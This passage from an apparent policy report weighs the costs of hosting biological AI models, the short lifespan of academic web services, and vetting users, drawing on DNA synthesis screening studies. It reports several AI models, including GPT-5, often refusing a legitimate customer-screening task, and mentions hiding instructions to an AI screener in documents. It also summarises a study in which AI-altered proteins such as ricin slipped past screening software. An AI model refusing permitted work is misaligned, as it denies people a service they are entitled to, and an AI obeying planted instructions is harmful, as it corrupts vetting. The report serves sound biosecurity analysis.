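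Computing becomes the main cost much sooner for a model like Evo 2. On two H100s with pay-per-use hosting, computing would cost more than engineering once the model was busy for about 3,500 hours a year, or 40% of the time. But an ordinary university laboratory is unlikely to train a model of that size from scratch. A group that can pay for such a training run, or has a partner that will, can probably find $70,000 for hosting.

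Fine-tuning someone else's large model can be cheap, but the new version needs as much memory as the original, so a laboratory with a small budget could end up with the hosting bill of a much richer one. It can avoid this by starting from a smaller version of the model. For example, the Evo 2 developers' page includes a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the genomes of Microviridae, a family of phages. This model should fit on the same $1.09-an-hour GPU as RFdiffusion.

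## Keeping a service running after the grant ends

The estimates above cover a service's first year. A journal may expect the service to run for five years, and by then the grant that paid for the tool may have ended and the student who wrote it may have left. On the same assumptions, five years of pay-per-use GPU time for the small protein model would cost $8,750. Paying an engineer to maintain the service for one month a year would cost $62,500 over the same period, and somebody would have to find that money after the project had officially ended.

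### Who looks after academic software

Research grants usually pay for a project with an end date, and many of the people on it have jobs that end when it does. According to *Challenges and recommendations to improve the installability and archival stability* (2019), small groups of graduate students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a PhD) typically write computational biology software. They can't maintain it for long, and some of their web pages go dead within months of publication.

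In *Persistence and Availability of Web Services in Computational Biology*, Schultheiss, Münch and colleagues (2011) surveyed 872 web service authors about who had built their services and who would maintain them. The 274 who replied rarely had a separate grant for the service. The paper's abstract gives the share of services built entirely by people without permanent jobs as 78%, but its results section gives 58%. For 54% of services, nobody had yet found a new maintainer. Respondents said that maintenance of 24% of services would stop when the original developers left, and only 13 respondents planned to keep maintaining their service from a new institution. The situation was probably worse than these figures suggest, since people whose services had shut down were harder to reach.

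Larger institutions seldom take over abandoned services. The US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), which runs some of the most popular tools in biology, told Schultheiss and colleagues that it did not have the staff or hardware to take on other people's software.

Universities have since hired more professional research software engineers, but public funding has become less secure. *10 quick tips for making your software outlive your job* (2025) warns that political and financial changes are putting many researchers out of work at the same time. A laboratory that loses its only programmer can sometimes borrow one from another laboratory nearby, but this is harder when that laboratory has also lost its programmer.

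### Why open code outlasts its developers

A developer who puts code and weights on a public website can then stop maintaining them. The website stores the files, users run the tool on their own computers, and anyone can repair it or host a new copy. But an API needs somebody to pay the bills, install security updates and restart it when it crashes.

Open projects can lose their developers. Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned*, studied 18,247 scientific projects and counted one as abandoned if nobody had changed its code for six months. Over a 15-year window, projects stayed active for 6.4 years on average. Code written for a particular publication lasted 3.9 years, and infrastructure shared by many fields lasted 7.4 years. Scientific projects outlived comparable non-scientific ones.

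At any given age, having a university developer in the core team was associated with an 8% higher risk of abandonment, and having a government developer with a 14% lower risk. These differences are small, and Malviya Thakur and colleagues identified developers crudely, by looking for email addresses ending in .edu or .gov, which would miss most universities and governments outside the United States. Abandonment is also much less serious for downloadable software than for a server, because people can keep using the last version.

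Song and Kurgan (2023) provide a more direct comparison in *Availability of web servers significantly boosts citations rates of bioinformatics methods*. In May 2023 they tried to use 100 tools, published between 2011 and 2021, for predicting protein function or disorder (a lack of fixed structure). Twenty-nine had once been available but had disappeared. About 19 of those had been offered only through a web server, six only as code and four as both.

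By their count, another 19 tools still worked through a server alone, and 25 still had both a server and code. Assuming that no developer added a server or code after publication, at least half of the server-only tools had disappeared, compared with at most one in seven of those that started with both. Publishing the code as well seems to help keep a tool available, although developers who do both may also be more diligent.

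The usual advice about closing a service also assumes that the developer can give the tool away. Schultheiss and colleagues recommend releasing the final source code, or a virtual machine that reproduces the server. *Protocol for integrated phosphoproteomic and proteomic analysis*, a guide to studying proteins in the mouse brain, suggests that users whose web server has disappeared look first for a version they can install themselves. A laboratory with a level 4 model would undo its managed access by following this advice. If it deletes the model instead, legitimate users lose their tool. It therefore needs another trustworthy host, and should probably find one before the grant ends.

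A gated download is easier to keep available after the grant ends. If the gate admits anyone who registers and accepts a licence, the website that distributes the tool can run it without the laboratory. But if a person has to approve each applicant, new users can't get access once that person stops responding.

### How long academic web services last

Researchers have surveyed these services repeatedly. Schultheiss and colleagues tested those in the annual web server issues of *Nucleic Acids Research*. They regard their results as an upper limit for the field because the journal's requirements are unusually strict. *On the lifetime of bioinformatics web services* (Kern, Fehlmann and Keller, 2020) covered many more journals and checked every day for 133 days. *What are microsatellites and how to choose the best tool*, a 2024 review of software that finds short repeated stretches of DNA, includes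 a small survey.

| Survey | Tools | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schultheiss and colleagues | 927 web services published 2003–2009 | Visits between June 2009 and October 2010, with test data where possible | 45% worked, 13% were broken, 9% were gone and 33% were impossible to test |
| Kern and colleagues | 2,396 web tools published 2010–2020 | Daily visits to each home page, April to August 2020 | About 90% of tools from 2019–2020 were online, but only 50% of those from 2010 |
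| Song and Kurgan | 100 protein predictors published 2011–2021 | Two attempts to reach the server or code, May 2023 | 58% were available, 29% had disappeared and 13% had never offered a server or code |
| *What are microsatellites and how to choose the best tool* | 74 tools for finding repeated DNA | Several attempts, 2023–2024 | 42 worked and 32 were inaccessible |

Kern and colleagues found that the availability of tools fell almost linearly with age, which implies that roughly 70% would still be online five years after publication. We would expect far fewer to last that long if, as the argument about academic developers suggests, hardly any laboratory had the money or staff to maintain a service.

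But a home page can load even when the program behind it is broken. Kern and colleagues counted a tool as available if its home page worked and didn't contain a phrase such as "has been discontinued", so they too call their figures an upper limit. Many services were also unreliable. Only 31% were online at every check, and 48% were online at some checks but not others, with the typical outage lasting a day.

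Kern and colleagues also tried to revive 47 tools from 2019 and 2020 that had been offline for two weeks, by emailing their authors. Fourteen were working again within a day, and about half came back eventually. Those fourteen were probably down because nobody had noticed or got round to fixing them, rather than for lack of money. These were new tools, though, and many of their developers were probably still in the same job, whereas an email about a ten-year-old server might reach no one.

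### What the surveys imply for GPU-hosted models

Many of the older tools probably ran on an ordinary server that the university already owned. Such a server can keep running for years at little cost to the laboratory, whereas a rented GPU shuts off when the laboratory stops paying. Pay-per-use hosting removes most of the cost of an idle model, but someone still has to fund the account. An always-on GPU service is therefore likely to shut down sooner after its grant ends than the servers in these surveys did. A lightly used model on pay-per-use hosting might last about as long as those servers.

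The surveys also cover developers who chose to offer a web service. Laboratories that hosted a model only because they were required to might take less care of it.

Managed access also requires more than a working home page. Someone has to answer applications, read the logs and follow up on suspicious requests, and none of these surveys measured anything comparable. Kern and colleagues recommend security updates at least every six months. Neglecting updates to an open tool mainly puts the users' data and the server at risk. If the tool is closed, an intruder could also copy the weights, so an unmaintained server may be more dangerous than one that has shut down.

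Developers may be most likely to stop maintaining the riskiest tools. Among tools published from 2010 to 2012, Kern and colleagues found that those online at some point in 2020 had about five times as many citations, on average, as those that were never online that year. They don't know whether popularity encourages maintenance or the reverse. If it does encourage maintenance, the developers of a level 4 model with a few dozen approved users would have little reason to keep it running.

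### Services that have lasted

The oldest services mostly belong to institutions with permanent staff. BLAST, which searches for similar DNA or protein sequences, dates from 1990, and people still use NCBI's web version thousands of times a day. The European Bioinformatics Institute runs a large collection of tools. Schultheiss and colleagues found that dedicated administrators maintained most such collections, but that outside developers could hardly ever add their own software.

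ColabFold shows how a small group can run a popular service with other people's computers. It predicts protein structures using models such as AlphaFold2, and its project page credits the original notebook (a web page that runs code) to three people. In the first of two computationally demanding steps, a search server looks for relatives of the user's protein. In the second, a neural network predicts the structure on a GPU. The second step can run on Google Colaboratory, which gives anyone with a Google login free use of a GPU (Mirdita, Schütze and colleagues, *ColabFold*, 2022). The developers had to provide only the search server, which has 28 processor cores and 768 gigabytes of memory.

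ColabFold's developers didn't remain solely responsible for running its search server. In July 2022 ColabFold announced a new server from the Korean Bioinformation Center. According to the ColabFold wiki, the server limits each user's requests, and people with large jobs should run the search on their own machines. They can do so because the software is open. A laboratory that wanted to keep its weights secret couldn't copy this arrangement, since the ColabFold notebook runs the model on a machine that the user controls. Google, which hosts the notebook, knows who has logged in but doesn't check whether they have a good reason to use the model.

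Galaxy, a website where biologists can run software without programming, is a closer match for managed access because the model runs on computers that the user doesn't control. When the Galaxy Project (2024) added ColabFold, it relied on Johns Hopkins University's research computing service for the search and on Frontera, a supercomputer in Texas, for the GPUs. Each user can run two searches and four structure predictions at once. Jobs may wait in a queue, and Galaxy asks users to contact the help forum only if the delay exceeds 24 hours. These limits and queues save money by making users wait, but most biologists can wait a day for a protein structure. Galaxy also has to track which user submitted each job, so it already has part of what managed access requires.

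PathogenWatch and Microreact, the two pathogen genomics services described earlier, give users clear graphics and cloud storage but, as Carter and colleagues point out, little freedom to change the analysis. That trade-off is reasonable for a hospital laboratory that wants a standard result, but it would suit a group developing a new method much less well.

The successful services have found a stable organisation to supply the computers, the staff or both. ColabFold and Galaxy did this by using capacity that someone else was already paying for. Such support can also end. Google, for example, could stop offering free GPUs at any time.

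### Journals may reject a managed release

Even a well-funded laboratory needs to publish, and journal rules can limit how it controls access to its tools. By 2011, *Nucleic Acids Research* had banned any registration, login or sign-up for tools in its web server issue, so even an email check would disqualify a tool. That issue is the most prominent place to publish such tools, and the journal accounts for more than 550 of the articles in Kern and colleagues' survey.

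For the same issue, the journal expects authors to keep a service running for at least five years. Song and Kurgan list two other journals that expect two or three. But Schultheiss and colleagues observed that most funding agencies offer no grants for this maintenance.

Funders and publishers often set requirements that favour open release, according to Carter and colleagues, and these are a separate obstacle to managed access. A rule that covers only code still lets a laboratory withhold the weights, which helps restrict access if the model is expensive to train. Editors can also make exceptions, as *Nature* did when it published AlphaFold3 without its code, but a less famous laboratory might not get one.

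These rules make sense because scientists need to check one another's results, and a result from a web service becomes impossible to reproduce once the service closes. Some of Schultheiss and colleagues' respondents also complained that other developers had changed their services without saying so, which made results inconsistent. A host could reduce this problem by keeping old versions available, as Kern and colleagues recommend. With pay-per-use hosting, an old version that nobody is running would cost little beyond storage, but someone would still have to keep it secure and compatible with newer machines.

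Rivera warns that other groups that want to build on a model but can't get its code may rebuild the whole tool, as the developers of OpenFold did with AlphaFold2. Rebuilding wastes effort and weakens the safeguard, since the new developers may release their version openly. A few of Carter and colleagues' interviewees thought detailed written methods could replace published code for some purposes, but such methods also make a tool easier to copy.

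### Careers reward hosting more than withholding

Tenure committees decide whether an academic gets a permanent job. Stephen Turner, who sits on such committees, doubts in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* that they would credit a managed release the way they credit open code and weights. He expects the cost of long-term hosting to make managed release even less attractive. His opinion is informed, but he offers no data on the committees' decisions.

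Hosting a model could still help its developer's career if committees pay attention to citations. In Song and Kurgan's sample, tools with a working web server but no available code received a median of 17.9 citations a year, compared with 5.9 for tools available only as code. Tools with both received a median of 16.9. The difference between that and the server-only figure could easily be due to chance, so publishing code in addition to a server seems to have brought no extra citations.

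Better predictions don't seem to explain the gap. Song and Kurgan found independent test results for 15 of the tools, and the ones with web servers were about as accurate as the rest. Causation could still run both ways, since developers have more reason to maintain a tool that people cite. Vetting would put off some casual users.

The comparison fits small predictors better than general models. Few people would want to fine-tune a program that predicts which parts of a protein are disordered, but dozens of published models are built on ESM-2, and its developers get credit from work that a restrictive API might have prevented. Academics therefore have more to lose by keeping the weights of a general model private than those of a specialised tool.

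### Whether free hosting would change what laboratories do

Many laboratories already host their tools without payment. Kern and colleagues' survey includes about 300 web tools from 2019 alone. Free hosting would help such developers, and more of them would probably offer a service. But hosting becomes managed access only if the laboratory also withholds the weights, and several developers already offer both an API and an open download. Free hosting without conditions would most likely lead to more models being available in both forms.

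Some academics would be easier to persuade because they already want to keep a tool closed for a while. People interviewed by Carter and colleagues mentioned developers who hope to commercialise their work, and biologists who need time to finish their experiments before competitors can use the model. For them, cost may be the main obstacle. Their interest could be temporary, though. A laboratory that planned to publish a model's weights after a year would have to be willing to change that plan if the model turned out to be dangerous.

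For other laboratories, a funder would have to offer free hosting on the condition that they withhold the weights. They would be giving up the form of release that tenure committees recognise, so the funder would need to offer more than GPU time. The host would have to keep the model running after the student left, let reviewers examine it and let other groups fine-tune it without taking a copy. The laboratory would also need a journal that accepted papers on tools that require a login.

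## What it takes to vet users

A login restricts access only if somebody decides who gets one. Rivera doubts that laboratories have the staff or judgement to make these decisions, but some tools require less of both than others.

### The checks at each risk level

Carter and Butchello suggest checks for each of NTI's four risk levels. Each higher level includes the checks from the level below and adds its own.

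| Risk level | What the developer confirms | Evidence that would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Nothing | None |
| 2, low | The applicant can be contacted and belongs to a relevant institution or group | A working email address or phone number, plus an institutional email address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation; a website if the institution is unfamiliar |
| 3, medium | The applicant is who they claim to be and takes part in science | A phone call, video call or government identity document, plus publications, an ORCID record (a researcher's online identifier and list of work), conference talks or an employer that works in the field |
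| 4, high | A specific project needs the tool | Grant documents, proof that an institution supports or oversees the project, or confirmation from a colleague who knows the plans |

These checks are for people who want the full model. For API access, the host can use the checks from one level down.

Software can do most of the checking at level 2. It can email the applicant a code and compare the address with a list of known institutions, so a person has to review only unfamiliar cases. GISAID and Addgene, a nonprofit that distributes DNA samples to laboratories, have similar checks.

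At level 3, someone has to speak to the applicant or inspect an identity document, then look for evidence of scientific work. Carter and Butchello also want applicants to complete training on preventing misuse, if a suitable course exists. Level 4 also requires documents that someone has to read and understand. A colleague's confirmation is harder to fake than a PDF, but the colleague may take days to reply.

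Companies that make DNA to order vet customers more strictly than level 4 requires for their riskiest orders, often asking for a biosafety officer's signed approval. Carter and Butchello accept less vetting for models because a model supplies only information, and its user still has to make the design in a laboratory.

### Identity is easier to confirm than purpose

A DNA company has to find out who a customer is, whether they belong to a legitimate scientific organisation and whether they have a good use for the sequence they ordered. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) treats these as separate problems. Two of its authors work for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva that writes customer screening forms for DNA companies.

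Identity is the most familiar of the three. Banks and social media companies already pay outside services to check identity documents online, and a laboratory could do the same.

Checking a user's purpose is much harder. DNA companies told IBBIS that customers often describe their plans only as "research purposes". A longer description doesn't necessarily help, because a reviewer who is an expert on one organism may know little about others. At one IBBIS workshop, a participant with a PhD in biomedical engineering had to assess sequences from a citrus disease, a malaria parasite and a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, among others, and came away with more sympathy for the people who do this job.

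*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models respond to dangerous biology questions, lists similar obstacles to giving verified scientists wider access: intent is harder to verify than identity, users can share their credentials, and impostors can fake them.

In practice, a reviewer can judge only whether an applicant's story is consistent. For example, a request for a model that designs gene therapy viruses makes sense from someone who has published on them for years. But a scientist with a real job, relevant publications and a harmful plan would pass every check in the table. Vetting works better against people who have no scientific background and would have to invent one.

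Rivera's objection that developers aren't equipped to judge trustworthiness is therefore strongest at level 4 and weak at level 2, where nobody has to judge anyone's character. The developers of a specialised tool may be unusually well qualified to vet users. A group that designs gene therapy viruses can tell whether a gene therapy project is plausible and whether it needs the tool, but it would also be deciding whether to help a competitor. The developers of a general model such as Evo 2, whose users might work on anything from crops to phages, would often know no more about an applicant's field than a DNA company does.

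### What vetting costs DNA companies

DNA synthesis companies are the best source of cost data because they have vetted customers for years. An industry group introduced screening commitments in 2009, according to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025). *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* describes a two-stage process. Companies usually check a customer's identity and basic legitimacy when the customer opens an account. They investigate the intended use only if software flags an order as containing a "sequence of concern", one that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

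Published estimates of the cost of checking a flagged order range from about $14 to more than $100. The lowest comes from *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026), which timed people doing the checks by hand. The checks took an average of 15.6 minutes per customer, or $14.04 at $54 an hour, a rate based on customer service salaries at a large DNA company.

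The same paper cites a much higher estimate of £73 per flagged order, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank. At $1.30 to the pound, that would pay for about an hour and three-quarters of staff time at the same wage. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) assumes €100, or roughly two hours. RAND adapted its model from the think tank's, so the two high figures aren't independent. RAND calls its assumption conservative and says some companies report costs of only $20.

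These figures are compatible if they cover different amounts of work. Acelas and colleagues measured the time until the screener decided to approve the order, reject it or ask for more information. They didn't count the time spent writing to the customer, reading the reply and verifying new documents. A simple case might take 15 minutes, while one that needs several emails and a biosafety officer's signature could easily take hours. The longer case could also take days to finish without much more staff time, since the company spends most of those days waiting.

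Much of this money is spent on clearing innocent people. RAND's experts predicted that screening rules would lead companies to flag 0.5% to 4% of orders and release 95% to 99% of those after review. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* reports that many organisations that commented on US screening guidance named manual review of false alarms as the greatest cost, because expert staff are expensive.

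### How much AI can help

Acelas and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could do the searching. They built 41 profiles from real life scientists and paired each with an invented order for a sequence of concern. For each profile, a screener had to check:

- whether the customer worked at the institution they named
- whether it was a genuine life sciences organisation
- whether the email domain belonged to it
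- whether the customer or institution was on a sanctions list
- whether either had done relevant work before

Five language models did these checks with web search alone, then again with access to publication and sanctions databases. Two of the paper's authors split the same profiles between them and checked them by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the extra databases got the best result of the AI models.

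| | By hand | Gemini 2.5 Pro with databases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the first four checks | 89.0% | 90.2% |
| Overall pass rate | 79.7% | 89.8% |
| Time per customer, including the human decision | 15.6 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Cost per customer | $14.04 | $1.18 |

The overall pass rate also covers the quality of the sources, whether they supported the screener's claims, and whether the screener found relevant earlier work. The AI's advantage was therefore mostly in documenting its answers. About $1.08 of the $1.18 total pays for a person to read the AI's report and decide, so a cheaper model would save little.

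The comparison probably favors the AI somewhat. Acelas and colleagues spent more effort refining the prompts than training the human screeners, and chose tasks that suit language models. With only 41 profiles, they could not reliably detect differences in accuracy smaller than about 10 to 14 percentage points on the first four checks. One author works for Aclid, which sells screening software. The models date from 2025, though, and newer ones may do better.

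Each person also faces four checks, so with 90% accuracy on each check, about a third of customers would have at least one wrong answer in their report if the errors were independent. Many of those errors wouldn't change the decision, but the reviewer has little more than a minute to spot the ones that would. The study didn't test whether the final decisions were right.

Nearly all the profiles also gave the customer's true identity. In a small separate test, Acelas and colleagues invented a company with a name and web address close to those of a real Belgian biotechnology firm. Eight of the ten AI configurations found accurate information about the real firm and used it to clear the fake one. An applicant could also hide instructions to the AI in a document or web page. A laboratory would have to guard against both tricks, for instance by checking each web address against an official register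 of research organisations.

Several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, often refused to do the screening, citing biosecurity concerns. A laboratory wouldn't have to build its own system from scratch, though. *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026) points to Cliver, a screening API released alongside the study.

### A thousand applicants a year

At Acelas and colleagues' rates, checking 1,000 applicants a year would take 260 hours and cost $14,040 by hand, or take about 42 hours and cost $1,180 with AI help. These checks roughly match the background search at level 3, but don't include the phone call or identity document.

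A host's work continues after the first decision. Some applicants will need to send more evidence, and some refused applicants will appeal. People change jobs, so the host should recheck its users periodically. If it offers an API, someone also has to read the logs. The table adds guesses for these tasks at the same $54 an hour. The number of appeals is based on the assumption that the host refuses 3% of applicants and every refused applicant appeals. The 3% figure is within the range RAND expects for flagged DNA orders.

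| Yearly task | Assumption | By hand | With AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check of 1,000 applicants | Measured cost per person | $14,040 | $1,180 |
| Renewal for 1,000 existing users | Same cost as the first check | $14,040 | $1,180 |
| Further questions to 200 applicants | One hour each | $10,800 | $10,800 |
| Appeals from 30 applicants | Two hours each | $3,240 | $3,240 |
| Reading logs and following up | Four hours a week | $11,232 | $11,232 |
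| **Total** | | **$53,352** | **$27,632** |

Using AI cuts the cost of the first check by 92% but the total cost of vetting by only 48%, because people still do the slow parts. Even with AI, vetting would cost about 16 times as much as GPU time for the small protein model, which would be $1,750 a year with moderate use.

The total leaves out legal advice, which small organisations that manage access already report as a cost. It also leaves out responsibility for mistakes. If an approved user used a model to cause serious harm, people would ask why the laboratory had given them access, and the laboratory would have no agreed standard to point to. As of July 2026, Acelas and colleagues knew of no jurisdiction that explicitly required even DNA companies to screen their customers. A university might reasonably not want a postdoc making these decisions on its behalf.

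Most academic tools, especially the riskiest, will have far fewer applicants. If a level 4 model attracts 40 applicants a year and each takes two hours to vet, the work would take 80 hours and cost $4,320, which a funded laboratory could probably afford. Start-up costs are harder to cover. If writing the criteria and training someone takes 100 hours, that adds $5.40 per applicant for a host with 1,000 applicants in its first year, but $135 per applicant for a laboratory with 40. The laboratory also has to train somebody new each time the trained person leaves.

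### Why DNA costs may not carry over to models

Some differences would make model users more expensive to vet than DNA customers. A DNA company investigates only the small share of orders that its software flags, whereas the developer of a level 3 or 4 tool has to look into everyone who wants a copy. The company also knows which sequence the customer wants, so it can search for earlier work on the organism the sequence comes from, but someone who applies to use a general model may not know yet what they will do with it. A biosafety officer who approves laboratory experiments may never see a project that takes place entirely on a computer, so the developer may have no approval to rely on.

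DNA companies can pay for vetting out of sales, while academic tools are usually free. The companies also have more time to vet customers. EBRC reports that gene-length DNA takes about a week to arrive, so a two-day check may not delay the customer much, whereas people who use an online tool expect an answer in minutes.

Other differences would make vetting cheaper. A model's host can approve someone once and let them send thousands of requests, whereas a DNA company may have to investigate the same customer again when they order a different sequence. The host can also accept a somewhat higher error rate, because a user who wants to build a harmful design may still have to get past a DNA company's checks. Those checks offer less protection if the tool can disguise dangerous sequences.

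Wages could raise or lower the cost. The $54 rate is for customer service work in a company. A graduate student may cost less per hour, but a professor who understands the applicant's project costs more and has less time to spare.

### Committees for human genomic data

Researchers who want detailed human genetic data already go through something close to a level 4 check. Carter and Butchello note that access to such data generally requires meeting stringent criteria, and that experts have recommended also managing access to AI models trained on the data.

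In the US, the National Institutes of Health shares much of this data through a database called dbGaP. A senior researcher with a permanent post describes the project, and an official at their institution signs the application. A data access committee of government staff then decides whether the project fits what the people who gave the data consented to. Approval lasts a year, after which the researcher has to report on the work and renew.

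The institution vouches for the person and the committee reviews the project, which is a sensible division. But the committee's decision is easier than a model host's would be, because the committee can compare a proposal with a written consent form, while no equivalent document lists the acceptable uses of a protein design model.

Committees also use a lot of staff time. If five people each spent 15 minutes on an application, the review would cost $67.50 at $54 an hour, almost five times as much as a single reviewer's check in the study by Acelas and colleagues. If the committee met once a month, even simple cases would wait an average of two weeks to be discussed. This cost and delay may be acceptable for a level 4 model with a few dozen users, but they would not suit a level 2 tool that scientists want to try out in an afternoon.

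The dbGaP rules also show that a simple requirement can shut people out. A graduate student has to work through a senior colleague, and an independent researcher has no institution to sign the form.

### Who gets wrongly refused

Most of the suggested checks test for a link to an established institution, which people at rich, well-known institutions can prove most easily. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that measures of legitimacy often disadvantage newer and poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South.

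DNA companies told Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian that in some sub-Saharan African countries, genuine scientists at well-established universities often write from personal email accounts. A host that required an institutional address would turn them away at level 2, the lowest level with any checks. Screening against sanctions lists can also flag innocent people who share a name with someone on the list, especially when their names were originally written in a different alphabet.

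Requiring formal biosafety approval can also be unfair to legitimate users. An early draft of the IBBIS form asked every established life sciences institution for a biosafety sign-off. Reviewers pointed out that some highly reputable laboratories, including ones funded by the Institut Pasteur, have no formal approval process.

Acelas and colleagues found that when AI models checked customers' email addresses, they missed a problem in 15.0% of cases for Chinese customers, compared with under 5% for other regions. These errors mostly worked in the customers' favour, because the models failed to flag reputable scientists who used personal addresses. Flagging them would have improved the models' scores but made vetting harder for those scientists. The result rests on 12 Chinese profiles, each checked by ten AI configurations, so two people could account for nearly all of the missed flags.

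The study probably understates how hard it is to vet less established researchers. Every customer in it had a discoverable publication, patent or affiliation, because Acelas and colleagues needed one to build the profile. Students, technicians and people at secretive start-ups often have no such record. A reviewer who finds nothing about them can't tell whether they are new to science or lying.

Different hosts may also treat the same person differently. In June 2025 NIST, the US government's standards agency, ordered DNA for tests that detect mpox, smallpox and related viruses. The first company flagged the smallpox sequence and asked for more information. NIST then sent the same order to other companies, whose procedures varied. A two-person start-up in Nairobi would probably get inconsistent treatment too.

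The usual remedy is to accept several kinds of evidence. When an institution is unfamiliar or can't provide a formal approval, the IBBIS form lets the DNA company look for any two of several alternatives, such as legal registration, biosafety training or a government permit. An online identity service can confirm who someone is without asking where they work. IBBIS has also written a dozen fictional customer profiles that DNA companies use to train their staff, and Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian want more examples from a wider range of countries. A laboratory could practise on the same profiles before vetting real applicants.

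One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted a person, rather than automated checks, to decide who gets access. Carter and Butchello ask platforms to publish their criteria and apply them consistently. Refused applicants should also get a reason, because they can't appeal properly without one, though a detailed reason could help an impostor try again.

Flexible vetting takes staff time. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian call the search for alternative evidence laborious, and the applicants who need it are the ones AI handles least well. A laboratory with no money for vetting will be tempted to accept only applicants from famous universities, which is cheap but unfair to everyone else.

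An API offers a better compromise, since the host could limit newcomers to a small number of requests at first if it can't fully verify them. This wouldn't help scientists who are unwilling to identify themselves at all. One interviewee told Carter and Butchello that some may not want to, because they fear their research interests could make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

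## What organisations that manage access report

Several organisations already control access to biological models or data, or have planned to in enough detail to know what the difficulties are. Carter and Butchello interviewed people at six of them while preparing NTI's framework, and describe the organisations without naming them. Microsoft, Google DeepMind, EvolutionaryScale and OpenAI are publicly known to have restricted access. Some of these four may be among the anonymous six, so there may be fewer than ten organisations in total.

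### Six anonymous cases

| Organisation | What it controls | How it controls access | Difficulties it named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small international organisation | A tool that disguises pathogen and toxin sequences to test DNA screening, and data from those tests | Considering tiers based on identity, affiliation and reason for access, with signed agreements | Staff time, legal fees, export controls |
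| Small foundation | Datasets for training biological AI tools | Users request access by email, then get a password and an API key | Legal and hosting fees, conflicting licence terms, liability |
| US national laboratory working on biodefence | Datasets, software, generative design models and systems that link models to experiments | Publishes some; will share design models with vetted collaborators; supervises outsiders who use the experimental systems | Scientists' preference for openness, no established way to assess risk |
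| International vaccine collaboration | Virus databases, AI models and experimental systems | Planning contract terms for partners and vetting for future users | Rules that differ between countries, export controls, liability |
| Funder that also develops tools | Databases, tools and general models for health and disease | Has released some smaller models; considering an API and a check of academic credentials | Little guidance on judging risk or choosing safeguards |
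| US national laboratory working on epidemics | A detailed simulation of how outbreaks would unfold in the US | Staff run it for federal agencies and brief them on the results | Limited computing capacity, few journals that accept closed models |

Only the two small organisations complained about money and staff. The first had already spent staff time on its plans and expected to spend more on every applicant. The foundation found that a single licence didn't suit everyone who contributed data, and working out an alternative took a lot of time and legal fees. Interviewees at the national laboratories reported no such trouble. They were confident that their computers could handle even very large models and that they had lawyers and established procedures for checking collaborators.

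The two small organisations' complaints seem to support the argument that only large institutions can afford managed access, but they are not evidence for Rivera's claim that servers would cost too much. Neither organisation was running a model on GPUs for outside users, and only the foundation, which hosts datasets, mentioned hosting fees. The complaints fit better with the earlier estimates, in which people cost far more than computing.

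The foundation also manages access despite the cost. Its system is simple enough for a university laboratory to copy, but it deals with an easier problem. The foundation removes sequences that match known pathogens and toxins, and it restricts access mainly to give contributors a head start on publishing or filing patents. Most of its users so far have been people it already knew. If an impostor got in, the most likely harm would be a contributor losing that head start. A laboratory with a level 4 model would need to be stricter.

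### Why the national laboratories had less trouble

The national laboratories have more staff and computers, but fewer users and less to decide. At the biodefence laboratory, funders generally decide who needs vetting, and the laboratory carries out the checks. The epidemic group's government sponsor told it to restrict the model, and the group thinks the decision would have been much harder without that instruction.

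Funders could give academics the same help at little cost by stating in the grant whether the finished model needs restricting and which kinds of user should have access. The laboratory would still have to check applicants, but it wouldn't have to devise a policy or defend it alone. Several of the other organisations had assessed their risks case by case and wanted better guidance, so they might value this help as much as free computing.

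The epidemic group avoids most of the usual work by never giving anyone the model. An agency asks about a scenario, the group runs it, and staff explain the results in a series of briefings. This gives the group excellent control, but each request takes a lot of labour. The approach would be unworkable for a protein model with a thousand users. Even with so few users, the computing each run needs creates a bottleneck. Carter and Butchello still record no significant resource problem, perhaps because the group regards waiting as normal.

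The biodefence laboratory's confidence is partly a prediction, because it had not yet shared its design models widely. It also has a reason to present itself as capable, since it hopes to host many more tools for outside partners. It may well be right, but a record of several hundred vetted users would be more convincing than one interview.

None of the six organisations is a typical university group, so it isn't obvious which of them such a group would resemble. A laboratory with one programmer is like the small organisations, because vetting is nobody's job. But its university employs lawyers, checks its own staff and often owns a computing cluster, which makes the laboratory more like part of a national laboratory. A professor, however, can't tell the university's lawyers what to work on. Six interviews with other kinds of organisation can't establish whether this is the main obstacle,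 but if it is, a university could remove much of it by assigning existing staff for a few days a year.

### Legal fees

The cost estimates in earlier sections left out lawyers, whom both small organisations mentioned. As a guess, 25 hours of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour would cost $10,000. That is more than the $8,750 estimated for five years of GPU time on the small protein model.

Managing access can be complicated even for a group that built its own model. The terms on training data may restrict what the developer can share, and export controls may apply if users live abroad. Nearly all of the six organisations used data or tools from outside partners, which may each have their own licence. The vaccine collaboration expects to combine pathogen data with human genomes and commercially sensitive material, and may need to treat each differently.

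Laboratories don't need to repeat most of this work for every model. Several interviewees asked for standard licences, and the funder that develops tools hopes to share the agreements and training materials it is writing. If 50 laboratories split the cost of one $10,000 agreement and each paid for two hours of legal advice to adapt it, each would spend about $1,000. A template wouldn't settle unusual export questions, but a laboratory with an ordinary protein model might not face any.

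### Microsoft's endowment for sensitive data

Microsoft has paid another organisation to manage access permanently. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could disguise dangerous proteins from the software that DNA companies use to screen orders. They used design tools to alter natural proteins of concern, converted the altered versions into DNA sequences, and ran those sequences through screening software. They also estimated by computer which ones were likely to remain hazardous. Some altered versions of proteins such as the poison ricin got past the screening.

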